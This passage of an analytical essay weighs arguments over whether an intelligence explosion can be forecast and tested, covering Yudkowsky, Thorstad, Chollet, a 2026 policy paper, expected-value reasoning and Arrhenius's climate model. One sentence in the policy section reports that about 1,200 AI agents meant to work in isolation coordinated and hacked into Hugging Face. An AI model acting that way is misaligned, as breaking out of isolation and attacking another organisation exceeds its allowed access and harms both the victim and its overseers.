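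Yudkowsky describes three positions on the size of k. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which returns grow only with the logarithm of the work invested. Suppose 1,000 units of work bring a return of 6.908, the natural logarithm of 1,000. Adding that return to the work raises the next return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI systems gradually speed up a world economy that already grows exponentially. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had debated the subject at length. Yudkowsky holds that k is far above 1 and that reinvestment would be fast.

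### What history can rule out

Yudkowsky then asks whether anyone has ever observed anything that should change the probability of these positions. He finds many such observations, and at first sight they point in different directions:

- **Chess programs.** Giving an unchanged program exponentially more computing power raises its rating only linearly. Better algorithms have done more. IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion.
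- **Economic growth.** World output has grown roughly exponentially, and faster than population, which suggests a k slightly above 1 for civilisation as a whole.
- **Science.** The number of papers doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970.
- **Hominid evolution.** It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

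Yudkowsky rejects picking one observation from this list and treating it as the precedent for AI. All the observations are true, so a good theory has to fit them all. He thinks it can do so only by describing the underlying causes, that is, how results depend on computing power, algorithms, working time and the ability of whoever does the work.

Yudkowsky borrows a warning from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped trying, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the old trade-off no longer held. Yudkowsky expects Moore's law to stop holding in a similar way if AI systems take over the engineering, because the doubling time depends on how fast human engineers work.

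He himself gives the obvious reply that anyone can count the transistors on a chip, while nobody has measured the "knowledge" or "difficulty" in his theory, and that other invented quantities might give entirely different answers. He also admits that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, which is much the same as Sumpter's complaint about models full of parameters that nobody can estimate.

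Yudkowsky's best example of evidence that rules out a possibility is his argument from brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. A mutation that let it do the same thinking with less energy would have allowed a smaller brain. Natural selection should have favoured that smaller brain if additional thinking had brought little benefit or additional neurons had hardly improved thinking. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better neural "software" must therefore have made more "hardware" worth the energy it used. Yudkowsky also takes the fact that brains grew only fourfold to refute models in which every steady gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware.

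The argument refutes a simple model but leaves the value of k open. Yudkowsky says that it gives almost no quantitative information, partly because the birth canal may have limited head size. He also accepts that the difficulty curves for evolution, for human engineers and for AI engineers are "almost certainly different". A fact about evolution's curve is relevant to the curve for AI engineers only if someone can say how the two are related.

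To make such reasoning open to inspection, he proposed a programme in three stages:

1. Each side writes down its position as growth curves, which state how much output a given investment brings. It also specifies which historical facts the curves must fit, so that history can falsify some of them.
2. Researchers put all the positions into one common model and make a table of which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and which observations cause trouble for each assumption.
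3. They give every curve in a broad range a prior probability, with simpler curves getting more, then update on history and calculate what the surviving curves imply.

For example, someone who believes that AI will reach the human level and then stop would have to draw a difficulty curve that turns sharply upwards at exactly that point, and explain why. Yudkowsky hoped for only a few crude yes-or-no answers. He did not expect a date, and wrote of the arrival of AI, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!"

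This largely meets Sumpter's demand for a loop between model and data. But the paper only proposes the programme, and Yudkowsky thought that completing it would take at least a doctoral thesis. He already believed that history falsifies most of the regular curves that avoid an explosion, and he admitted that if a trustworthy-looking model contradicted this, he probably could not help expecting to find a mistake in it. Until someone works through the curves, his belief is an informed guess about the result.

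### The more premises, the more ways to fail

Chalmers's three premises, at 80% each, gave his conclusion a 51% chance. With five independent premises the figure falls to 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Yudkowsky anticipated a version of this objection. He worried that defending one view at length makes it look like "a huge edifice of argument that could potentially topple", while its rivals look simple because nobody has examined them as closely. He wrote that denying each of his premises is also an argument, one against an explosion, and that if those denials sound no more plausible than the premises, the rival views are no stronger than his.

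That is a fair answer to a rival who makes a definite forecast, such as that AI will speed up the economy at a manageable pace, because that forecast also relies on several premises. A sceptic who merely doubts that an explosion will happen has an easier task, because the argument fails if any of its five premises is false, and the chance of that is 67%. But 33% is only the probability that this argument is sound. If it fails, an explosion might still happen in some other way, and putting the chance of that at 10% brings the total probability of an explosion to about 39%.

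Tests can raise these figures considerably, but how much depends heavily on which premise they leave untouched. If they raised all five premises to 95%, the probability that all are true would be 77%. If they raised four to 99% and left one at 50%, that probability would be 48%, and further work on the other four could not raise it above 50%.

### Is there evidence for the growth premise?

Thorstad considers the premise about growth the weak one. He grants for the sake of argument that AI systems may approach human intelligence, and disputes only that their intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate. In a 2022 working paper, he called the case for an explosion "surprisingly thin". The published version omits that phrase, but its conclusion is much the same.

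Thorstad demands extraordinary evidence, which puts the burden of proof on the proponents. They must do more than show that nothing rules out such growth. He then gives several reasons to expect growth to slow.

Thorstad argues that ideas become harder to find, much as fish become harder to catch in a pond that nobody restocks. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one. He thinks AI researchers would meet the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from who works on them. Bottlenecks could also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster without limit and one-tenth cannot, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. He adds that chip makers are approaching physical limits, with transistors only about ten times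 as wide as a typical atom.

He also doubts that intelligence keeps pace with hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

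Thorstad finds that the philosophers who defend the idea of an intelligence explosion offer little evidence for it. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a relatively small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from a time when easy discoveries had yet to be made, and that it cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement.

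Bostrom's model makes it easier to see what a proponent has to show. It gives the growth rate of intelligence I as

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\text{design effort}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

where recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Once the AI system does its own design work, the effort is proportional to I. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and growth is linear. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential and may be quite slow. Bostrom gets his explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that growth is proportional to I² and reaches infinity in a finite time.

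Bostrom supported this assumption with Moore's law, supposing that capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But the effort was not constant, as the eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research shows. The indirect check worked here because Bostrom's assumption about the past could be tested, and it turned out to be wrong.

However, the same figures do not rule out an explosion. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 would multiply hardware capacity by about three million, while the research needed for each doubling rose only by a factor of 18. If AI systems did all the research, their output could keep ahead of the growing difficulty by rising with just the fifth root of capacity, since the fifth root of three million is about 20. If their output instead rose by a fixed amount with each doubling of capacity, it would eventually fall behind.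 This rough calculation ignores the time it takes to build factories, but it shows that Thorstad and his opponents need evidence on how much more research AI systems can do when they have more computing power.

Chess ratings are a poor guide to whether AI improvement is exponential, because the answer depends on whether improvement is measured in ratings or in odds of winning. On the Elo scale, each fixed gain in rating multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by the same factor, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that shows exponential improvement. The odds of winning are one such measure, but nobody knows whether ratings or odds better indicate an AI system's ability to do research.

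His argument is most convincing against forecasts of the largest gains. He disputes the idea that growth would continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but he concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His objections would be weaker against an explosion that compressed ten years of progress into one and then levelled off, because it would need far fewer rounds of improvement.

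### Two readings of the history of science

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the deep learning software Keras, also appealed to history in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that the world is already full of systems that improve themselves, and that science is perhaps the closest to a self-improving AI. Scientists use their discoveries to make further discoveries, yet in his view their progress has been roughly linear, with physics advancing no more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. He attributed this to bottlenecks. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and specialise more narrowly, and a system with more capable parts has more trouble coordinating them. He expected AI to contribute to this process without changing its pace much.

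Yudkowsky replied point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded as the Singularity Institute. He rejected the claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially in practice, citing world economic output as a counterexample, and he found "linear" an odd description of the past 10,000 years. He broadly agreed with Chollet's description of recent science but disagreed about the cause.

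Yudkowsky blamed the people doing the research, arguing that human institutions waste much of their effort and that each newborn has to learn everything from the beginning because nobody can copy knowledge from one brain to another. A single AI system need not have either problem. As evidence that people combine their abilities badly, he cited a chess game that Garry Kasparov won alone against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves online and were led by four chess masters.

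Both men can therefore explain the same history. Progress will look linear if problems get harder as fast as the number of scientists grows, or if each additional scientist contributes less because large groups work badly together. The record of recent science is about equally likely under either explanation (a Bayes factor close to 1), even though the two imply quite different things about AI. Yudkowsky had noticed this in 2013. In a footnote on the slow pace of science, he wrote that he suspected social causes, and gave increasing difficulty as a "less cynical" alternative.

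Separating the two explanations would require giving the same problems to different researchers. MIRI's reply offers one such case: AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed in three days what human players had learned over many generations. So human progress on a problem does not always show how hard the problem is for a machine. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play as many practice games as its computers allow and find out at once who won. AI research has no complete set of rules, and some of its experiments are slow and expensive. AlphaGo Zero refutes the general claim that no single system can outdo civilisation's accumulated efforts, but Chollet can still argue that research is a different kind of problem.

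Yudkowsky's own guesses allow for substantial bottlenecks. He thought that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, which would still fit fifty years of progress into one. He guessed that giving the researchers of 2017 processors a thousand times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold.

### The step that joins the premises

A forecast can fail even when the premise that was tested is correct, because the inference from that premise to the conclusion can be wrong. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated how much computing power would match the human brain, and argued that Moore's law would continue until supercomputers had it. As Yudkowsky recounts, those supercomputers arrived in 2008, several years ahead of Moravec's schedule, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Moravec was right to expect the hardware,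 but checking that forecast could not test his further assumption that sufficient hardware would bring human-level AI.

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on a similar step. Researchers can measure how fast chips improve, how much research each improvement takes and how quickly brains evolved, but in all of these cases people or natural selection did the work. The forecaster has to assume that the same relationships, or others derived from them, will hold when AI systems do the work, and will keep holding through many rounds of improvement. Testing the premises can expose a bad argument, as it did with the assumption of constant effort behind Moore's law, but it cannot make the forecast more probable than this additional assumption.

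Researchers could test the assumption before an explosion begins. Fermi's team pulled the last rod out of the pile in stages. Each time, the neutron level rose and then settled at a value proportional to 1/(1 − k), so the team could track k as it approached 1. AI researchers could try something similar while AI systems do only part of the research, by measuring how much the systems' contribution speeds up the next improvement. Economists have begun to estimate a related quantity, the returns to research.

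Fermi also had a reason to trust his readings beyond the threshold. He understood neutrons and uranium well enough to calculate, before the team laid the bricks, that the pile would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands the algorithms of thought nearly as well. The k of AI research could fall as the easy discoveries run out, or rise as AI systems take over work that people had been slowing down. A measurement made while people still do much of the research would be good evidence about the next few improvements but weaker evidence about each one after that.

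## The view that preparation cannot wait for a test

Testing the premises of a forecast takes time, and so does negotiating a treaty or passing a law. If AI research accelerates as much as some forecasters expect, the years in which governments would normally gather evidence and respond could shrink to months. Some researchers therefore think critics are wrong to expect a forecast to be tested before governments prepare for it. A scientist can suspend judgement until there is better evidence, but a government that waits is choosing not to prepare, and its citizens will bear the loss if the forecast was right.

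### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026, more than twenty researchers argued to governments that preliminary evidence suggests a software intelligence explosion is possible, and that the stakes are too high to leave preparation until later (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They all wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

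People who hold this view start from how much AI research AI systems already do. By Anthropic's own measurements, AI systems carried out 26% of its research and development in August 2026 with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI systems will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028.

The paper then estimates how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, tokens being the pieces of text that language models read and write. In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on work that would occupy a person for up to a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

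$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^{5}} = 2 \times 10^{7}$$

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, so their range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people who do this work at the leading companies now. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will cost about as much to run as today's systems.

Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more. The paper uses the returns to research, r, to assess whether the workforce could grow fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates when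 r is above 1, and published central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

Using averages of those estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^{9}}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

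This calculation assumes that AI systems do all the research, r stays constant and nothing else slows progress. The paper acknowledges that these conditions are uncertain. The 90% credible intervals for r in the three areas are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of them r could be below 1, in which case progress would fade. The evidence on whether experiments will need ever more compute is mixed. Nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate, or direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would delay research. Chan and colleagues also leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work, so people could disagree about whether one had started even while it was happening.

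### Why waiting could be costly

They argue for acting anyway because preparation may come too late if it waits. AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Legal and institutional safeguards can also take years to set up. "Once an intelligence explosion begins," they write, "the window for action may close." Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a similar imbalance, in which AI capabilities could speed up relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond.

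The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse had made a broader version of the argument in their 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought. They ask the reader to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

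MacAskill and Moorhouse do not think that everything is urgent. Someone who searches for new drugs by hand today may find that AI systems soon do far more of the same work, so that job can wait. Other opportunities disappear:

- **Treaties and appointments.** A treaty can take years to negotiate, and the politicians and company heads in office when an explosion begins may stay there until it is over.
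- **Bargains between rivals.** The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. They could agree to share only while neither knows who will win, because the winner would have no reason to sign afterwards.
- **The influence of AI researchers.** They can refuse to work for a company that behaves recklessly, but the threat is empty once the company no longer needs them.

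MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance once there is smoke in the kitchen. The comparison is apt about timing, but an insurer can set a premium because it has records of thousands of fires, and nobody has a record of intelligence explosions. An explosion would leave no time to prepare, but that doesn't make it any more likely, and governments sensibly ignore many disasters that would also leave no time to prepare.

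### When preparation pays

Suppose that preparing costs 1 unit and that an unprepared society would lose 200 units in an intelligence explosion. If preparation cuts the loss by a tenth, it saves 20 units when an explosion happens and nothing when it does not. With p as the probability of an explosion, preparing is worthwhile on average if

$$20p > 1, \quad \text{that is, if } p > 5\%$$

Even someone who is 90% certain that there will be no explosion should still prepare, because the expected saving is 2 units. This is the best part of the case for preparing, and it shows why a forecast can be worth acting on before anyone has confirmed it.

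Informed people's estimates of p differ far too widely for the calculation to give a reliable answer. A sceptic who demands extraordinary evidence, as Thorstad does, might say 0.1%. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an explosion is more likely than not this century. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53% of the machine learning researchers in a 2023 survey gave it a probability of at least 50%.

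| Probability of an explosion | Expected saving from spending 1 unit |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 1 |
| 50% | 10 |

At the bottom of the range the government wastes nearly all its money, and at the top it gets back ten times what it spent. Averaging doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the ordinary average of 0.1% and 50% is about 25%, well above the threshold, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 2.2%, below it. Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay about catastrophe from uncontrolled AI, that means are misleading when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

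When a government makes a single decision based on expected losses, it should use the ordinary average of the estimates, provided it knows how much weight each one deserves. In this example, it should prepare if it gives the 50% estimate a weight of more than about a tenth. Deciding whether the weight is that high is easier than finding the exact value of p, but it is still a matter of judgement.

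### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not put such numbers into a sum at all. They are computer scientists at Princeton, and their target is the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail here:

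1. **Past cases.** An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough to extinction caused by AI.
2. **A reliable theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and how governments will handle it.
3. **The forecaster's judgement.** People can trust a judgement without an explanation if the forecaster has a good record, but a good record on elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting something so different.

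They illustrate the third problem with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Among the AI experts, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and a quarter of them said 12% or more. Among people with a strong forecasting record, the median was 0.38%, and the lowest quarter gave figures close to zero.

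A longer track record would not necessarily help. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet one common scoring rule would need around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better, and another rule would need around a trillion.

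These arguments apply only partly to an intelligence explosion. An explosion need not lead to extinction, so its probability depends on fewer unknowns. Forecasters can also measure the returns to research, although estimates fall on both sides of 1 and so leave the probability very uncertain. The example of the two forecasters concerns very small risks, so it does not rule out telling a forecaster who says 10% from one who says 50%, given enough similar events to compare them on. But there are no such events for intelligence explosions, and this lack of past cases is the more serious problem.

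Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a guessed number is not a justification. They warn against assuming a potential loss so large that it alone determines the decision. In the example above, a loss of 20,000 instead of 200 would lower the threshold to 0.05%, below even the sceptic's estimate. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any expense. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God.

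Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader of their essay objected that people who distrust forecasts of AI risk should also be less sure about the effects of a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof lies with those who want the restrictions. Placing the burden there does not reduce the risk, though it may be a good rule for a free society.

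### Measures that need no precise probability

Public money also has other uses, which is why Sumpter wanted funding bodies to demand a minimum of evidence. Those uses raise the threshold in the example. If the same unit spent on another project would reliably save 5 units, preparing is the better choice only when the probability p is above 25% (20p > 5).

Häggström replied that funders should consider that climate research already received more money than research on intelligence explosions. This is a sensible point about where to spend additional money, because a neglected field may still have cheap and useful work to do. But it does not help if Sumpter is right that nobody knows where to begin.

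A more promising reply is to choose measures that would be useful even without an explosion. If a measure costs 1 unit and brings 0.9 units of benefit regardless, its net cost is 0.1 and the threshold falls from 5% to 0.5%. If that benefit is 0.99 units, the threshold is 0.05%, and even the sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1% should agree to the measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend such measures, and so do Narayanan and Kapoor, who want policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible.

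Chan and colleagues ask governments for three things, and their proposals differ in how well they pass this test:

- **Information.** Companies would report how much of their AI research AI systems do and how fast those systems improve, and independent auditors would check.
- **Control over the pace.** Governments would set safety conditions for continued development and prepare ways to pause particular research projects. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper, adds a "speed limit" on the growth of capabilities.
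- **Preparation for the effects.** Governments would write emergency plans, pay for better medical defences against engineered diseases, and set legal limits on their own use of AI.

Some preparations would be useful whether or not an intelligence explosion happens. One is giving regulators more information about AI development. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working in isolation coordinated with one another and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Regulators have good reason to want to know about such incidents in any case. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, information about the automation of AI research currently depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study based on 25 interviews, found that participants disagreed about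 whether regulators should set "red lines" but that almost all favoured more transparency. Better medical defences are another such preparation, because they would be useful in any pandemic.

A limit on the pace of AI progress is much harder to defend this way. It would delay medical treatments and other benefits, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse it to hold back every company except one it favours. If the limit did 10 units of harm and still prevented 20, it would be worthwhile only if the probability of an explosion were above 50%. There is also disagreement about whether to slow progress or speed it up. Besides safety rules that might slow development, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest making faster progress on algorithms now. This would leave less room for improvement when AI systems take over the research, making the explosion more gradual. That could help if software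 is close to its limits, but it could also bring the explosion forward before anyone is ready.

Chan and colleagues offer a partial answer: prepare such powers in advance and use them only as evidence emerges. Building the means to pause a research project is less disruptive than pausing it. On this view, governments don't need to wait for a direct check before preparing, but indirect checks become more important because governments still need to know early when to use these powers.

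### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Acting on a forecast can also make it harder to test. If governments heed a warning and prevent an explosion, observers learn little from its absence about whether the warning was correct. Suppose that, if nobody intervenes, an explosion by a certain date has a probability of 80% if the feedback is strong and 5% if it is weak, and that regulation lowers these figures to 10% and 1%. Under regulation, the date will probably pass without an explosion whether the feedback is strong or weak.

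| | Chance of no explosion if feedback is strong | Chance of no explosion if feedback is weak | Probability of strong feedback, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 20% | 95% | falls to 17% |
| Governments regulate | 90% | 99% | falls to 48% |

If no intelligence explosion happens, that is strong evidence against the forecast if AI was not regulated, but hardly any evidence if it was. Those who gave the warning will then say that it worked, their critics will say that there was never any danger, and the outcome will be almost equally consistent with both explanations.

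A forecast should therefore state what it assumes people will do. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated this with an asteroid heading for Earth. People would try to divert it, and the probability of a collision might fall almost to zero, but it would be absurd to conclude from this that nobody needs to divert it. The reader thought it hopeless to look for a clear picture of what would happen with AI without precautions, because companies make their systems more controllable simply to sell a better product. A forecaster can still compare two specific policies, such as allowing fully automated AI research and forbidding it. The Future of Life Institute considers an explosion far more probable if companies take the risk of automating the research.

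Some precautions do not interfere with the test. Better vaccines, for example, could reduce the harm from an intelligence explosion without changing the speed of AI research, so a forecast about that speed would be just as easy to check.

A deliberate slowdown causes a different problem, because many forecasts assume that developers will go as fast as they can. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and Stan reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models by late September. Suppose someone had forecast that AI systems would do all AI research by the end of 2028 if companies pushed ahead at full speed. If companies slow down and the date passes without full automation, the forecast has not strictly failed, because its condition was not met.

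Adding the length of the pause to the deadline is a reasonable but rough correction, because a company that stops training new models can still do research with the ones it has, and its competitors may not pause. Forecasters may also be tempted to blame every missed date on a slowdown, much as Chalmers's defeaters could excuse almost anything if he had defined them more loosely. They can guard against this by saying in advance which kinds of slowdown would count and how much delay each would explain. For example, a pause of a few weeks might excuse a forecast for being a few months late, but not three years late.

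## Whether climate science is a fair comparison

People who defend forecasts of an intelligence explosion often compare them to climate projections for 2100, which nobody can check until then but few critics want to call worthless. However, climate scientists have more than a century of measurements to rely on, and people forecasting an intelligence explosion may have no comparable evidence.

### How the two sides use it

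Häggström made the comparison in his reply to Sumpter, to support his argument that a forecast can be scientific if it follows from tested premises. Scientists use climate models to derive claims about the climate of 2100 from things they can observe, such as the greenhouse effect, the carbon cycle and the water vapour feedback (warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat). He wrote that no serious thinker calls these claims unscientific.

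Sumpter accepted that hypotheses lie on a spectrum of support, but replied that climate science was so much better developed mainly because it had more data, not because people had thought about it for longer. He therefore granted Häggström's logic but didn't think it moved an intelligence explosion very far along the spectrum. Another reader of the blog added that scientists know fairly well which factors influence the climate. He also thought the temperatures forecast for 2100 were plainly possible, since Swedes experience them for short periods every year. Nobody, he said, has met the kind of intelligence that an explosion would produce.

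A similar argument arose over longtermism. Max Daniel, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that climate change and AI safety differ in degree but not in kind. Masrani replied with his distinction between laws and trends. Climate scientists can use the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, for example, which gives how much water vapour air can hold at each temperature. He asked what the corresponding laws are for superintelligence.

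Masrani also complains that longtermists cite the record of forecasting selectively. They cite climate science to show that long-range prediction is possible, but cite *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*, two warnings about population and resources, to show that planning on short-term predictions has a terrible record. Both claims can be true, since some forecasts succeed and others fail, but anyone who makes both should explain why a forecast about AI is more like the ones that succeeded.

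His use of climate science is also inconsistent. In an appendix, he relies on Nate Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise* to argue that climate forecasts for eighty or a hundred years ahead are practically meaningless, and that only modest claims based on physical law deserve confidence. If he is right, climate science is a poor example of laws making long-range prediction possible. However, Silver's book came out before anyone had systematically scored old climate projections, and they scored better than the appendix suggests.

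### A calculation from moonlight

The oldest success story in climate science dates from 1896, when the Swedish physical chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how carbon dioxide (CO₂) affects the Earth's temperature. He wanted to know whether changes in CO₂ could explain the ice ages, not to predict the future. *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context* (Crawford, 1997) traces his interest to debates in the Stockholm Physics Society about the cause of the ice ages. The geologist Arvid Högbom had told the society that the amount of CO₂ in the air might once have been several times greater, or considerably smaller.

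Arrhenius needed to know how strongly CO₂ and water vapour absorb infrared radiation, the heat that the ground gives off. Nobody could measure this in a laboratory under the right conditions, so he used readings that the American astronomer Samuel Langley had made for another purpose. Between 1885 and 1887, Langley had measured the heat that reaches the Earth from the full moon. When the moon is low in the sky, its rays pass through more air, and therefore more CO₂, than when it is overhead. The amount of water vapour in the air also varied from night to night. By comparing the readings, Arrhenius could estimate how much heat each gas absorbed.

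He then built what was in effect the first climate model:

1. He divided most of the Earth's surface into districts of 10 degrees of latitude by 20 degrees of longitude, and estimated the temperature and humidity of each one in four seasons.
2. He wrote equations for the heat that the ground, the air and space exchange, treating the whole atmosphere as one layer with a single temperature.
3. He changed the amount of CO₂ and calculated the temperature at which incoming and outgoing heat would balance again.
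4. He assumed that relative humidity stays constant, so that warmer air contains more water vapour. He added the extra vapour and calculated the temperature again.

The work took him most of 1895. Crawford reports estimates of between 10,000 and 100,000 separate calculations, all of them by hand.

Arrhenius, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature*, found that the temperature rises by nearly equal steps each time CO₂ increases by the same factor. If S is the warming from a doubling, a change in concentration from C₀ to C brings a warming of

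$$\Delta T = S \log_2 \frac{C}{C_0}$$

In 1896, Arrhenius calculated that a 50% increase in CO₂ would cause 3.4°C of warming. If warming is proportional to the logarithm of the CO₂ concentration, a doubling would cause roughly 5.8°C (3.4 / log₂ 1.5). Scientists now call the warming from a doubling the climate sensitivity. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *By the Light of the Silvery Moon*, a commentary on the 1896 paper, give Arrhenius's value as about 6°C and the modern expectation as about 2.5 to 4°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave the same likely range in 2021, with a best estimate of 3°C, about half of Arrhenius's figure.

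Arrhenius came that close partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. Langley's readings did not extend to wavelengths near 15 micrometres, where CO₂ does most to warm the planet, and the resulting errors in absorption made Arrhenius's answer too high. He also treated the atmosphere as a single layer, which made his answer too low because it left out the high, cold, dry air where CO₂ has the greatest effect. Archer and Pierrehumbert say that correct absorption data in the same model would have given only modest warming, while Arrhenius's data in a modern model would have given an extraordinarily large amount. Arrhenius warned that he had extrapolated beyond the range of Langley's data to get his values for a doubling of CO₂ or more.

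Archer and Pierrehumbert conclude that Arrhenius was "more lucky than right" on the specific number, but they consider him entirely right about the conceptual framework. In that framework, the planet warms until the energy leaving it matches the energy arriving, and water vapour and melting ice amplify the change. Climate scientists still calculate this energy balance, with far better data.

### What Arrhenius got wrong

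Arrhenius also predicted how fast the CO₂ would accumulate. Högbom had worked out that industry burned about 500 million tons of coal a year, which released about a thousandth as much CO₂ as the air already contained. In a popular lecture in February 1896, Arrhenius estimated how long this would take to double the amount in the air. Archer and Pierrehumbert give his answer as 1,000 years, while Crawford reports 500 years, or 3,000 if the oceans absorb part of the gas. By 1904, according to NASA Earth Observatory, he thought industry might change the concentration noticeably within a few centuries.

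These estimates were much too slow because the use of fossil fuels grew. At a constant thousandth a year, doubling takes 1,000 years if all the gas stays in the air. If emissions instead start at a thousandth and grow by, say, 3% a year, the number of years n follows from

$$0.001 \times \frac{1.03^{n} - 1}{0.03} = 1, \quad \text{so } n \approx 116$$

By 2011, the carbon dioxide concentration was already about 30% above the figure Arrhenius used. Archer and Pierrehumbert think his estimate was reasonable when he made it, since only great conviction or "wild-eyed alarmism" would lead someone to extrapolate exponential growth so far ahead. Masrani warns against the same kind of extrapolation, but in this case the cautious assumption that emissions would stay level was wrong.

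Arrhenius was wrong about the consequences as well. He told his audience in 1896 that their descendants would live "under a warmer sky" and in a less harsh environment. In his 1908 book *Worlds in the Making*, quoted in Distillations, he hoped for "more equable and better climates". He was also only partly right about the ice ages. He attacked the theory that changes in the Earth's orbit had caused them, but scientists now think that orbital changes set their timing and that CO₂ amplified the cooling.

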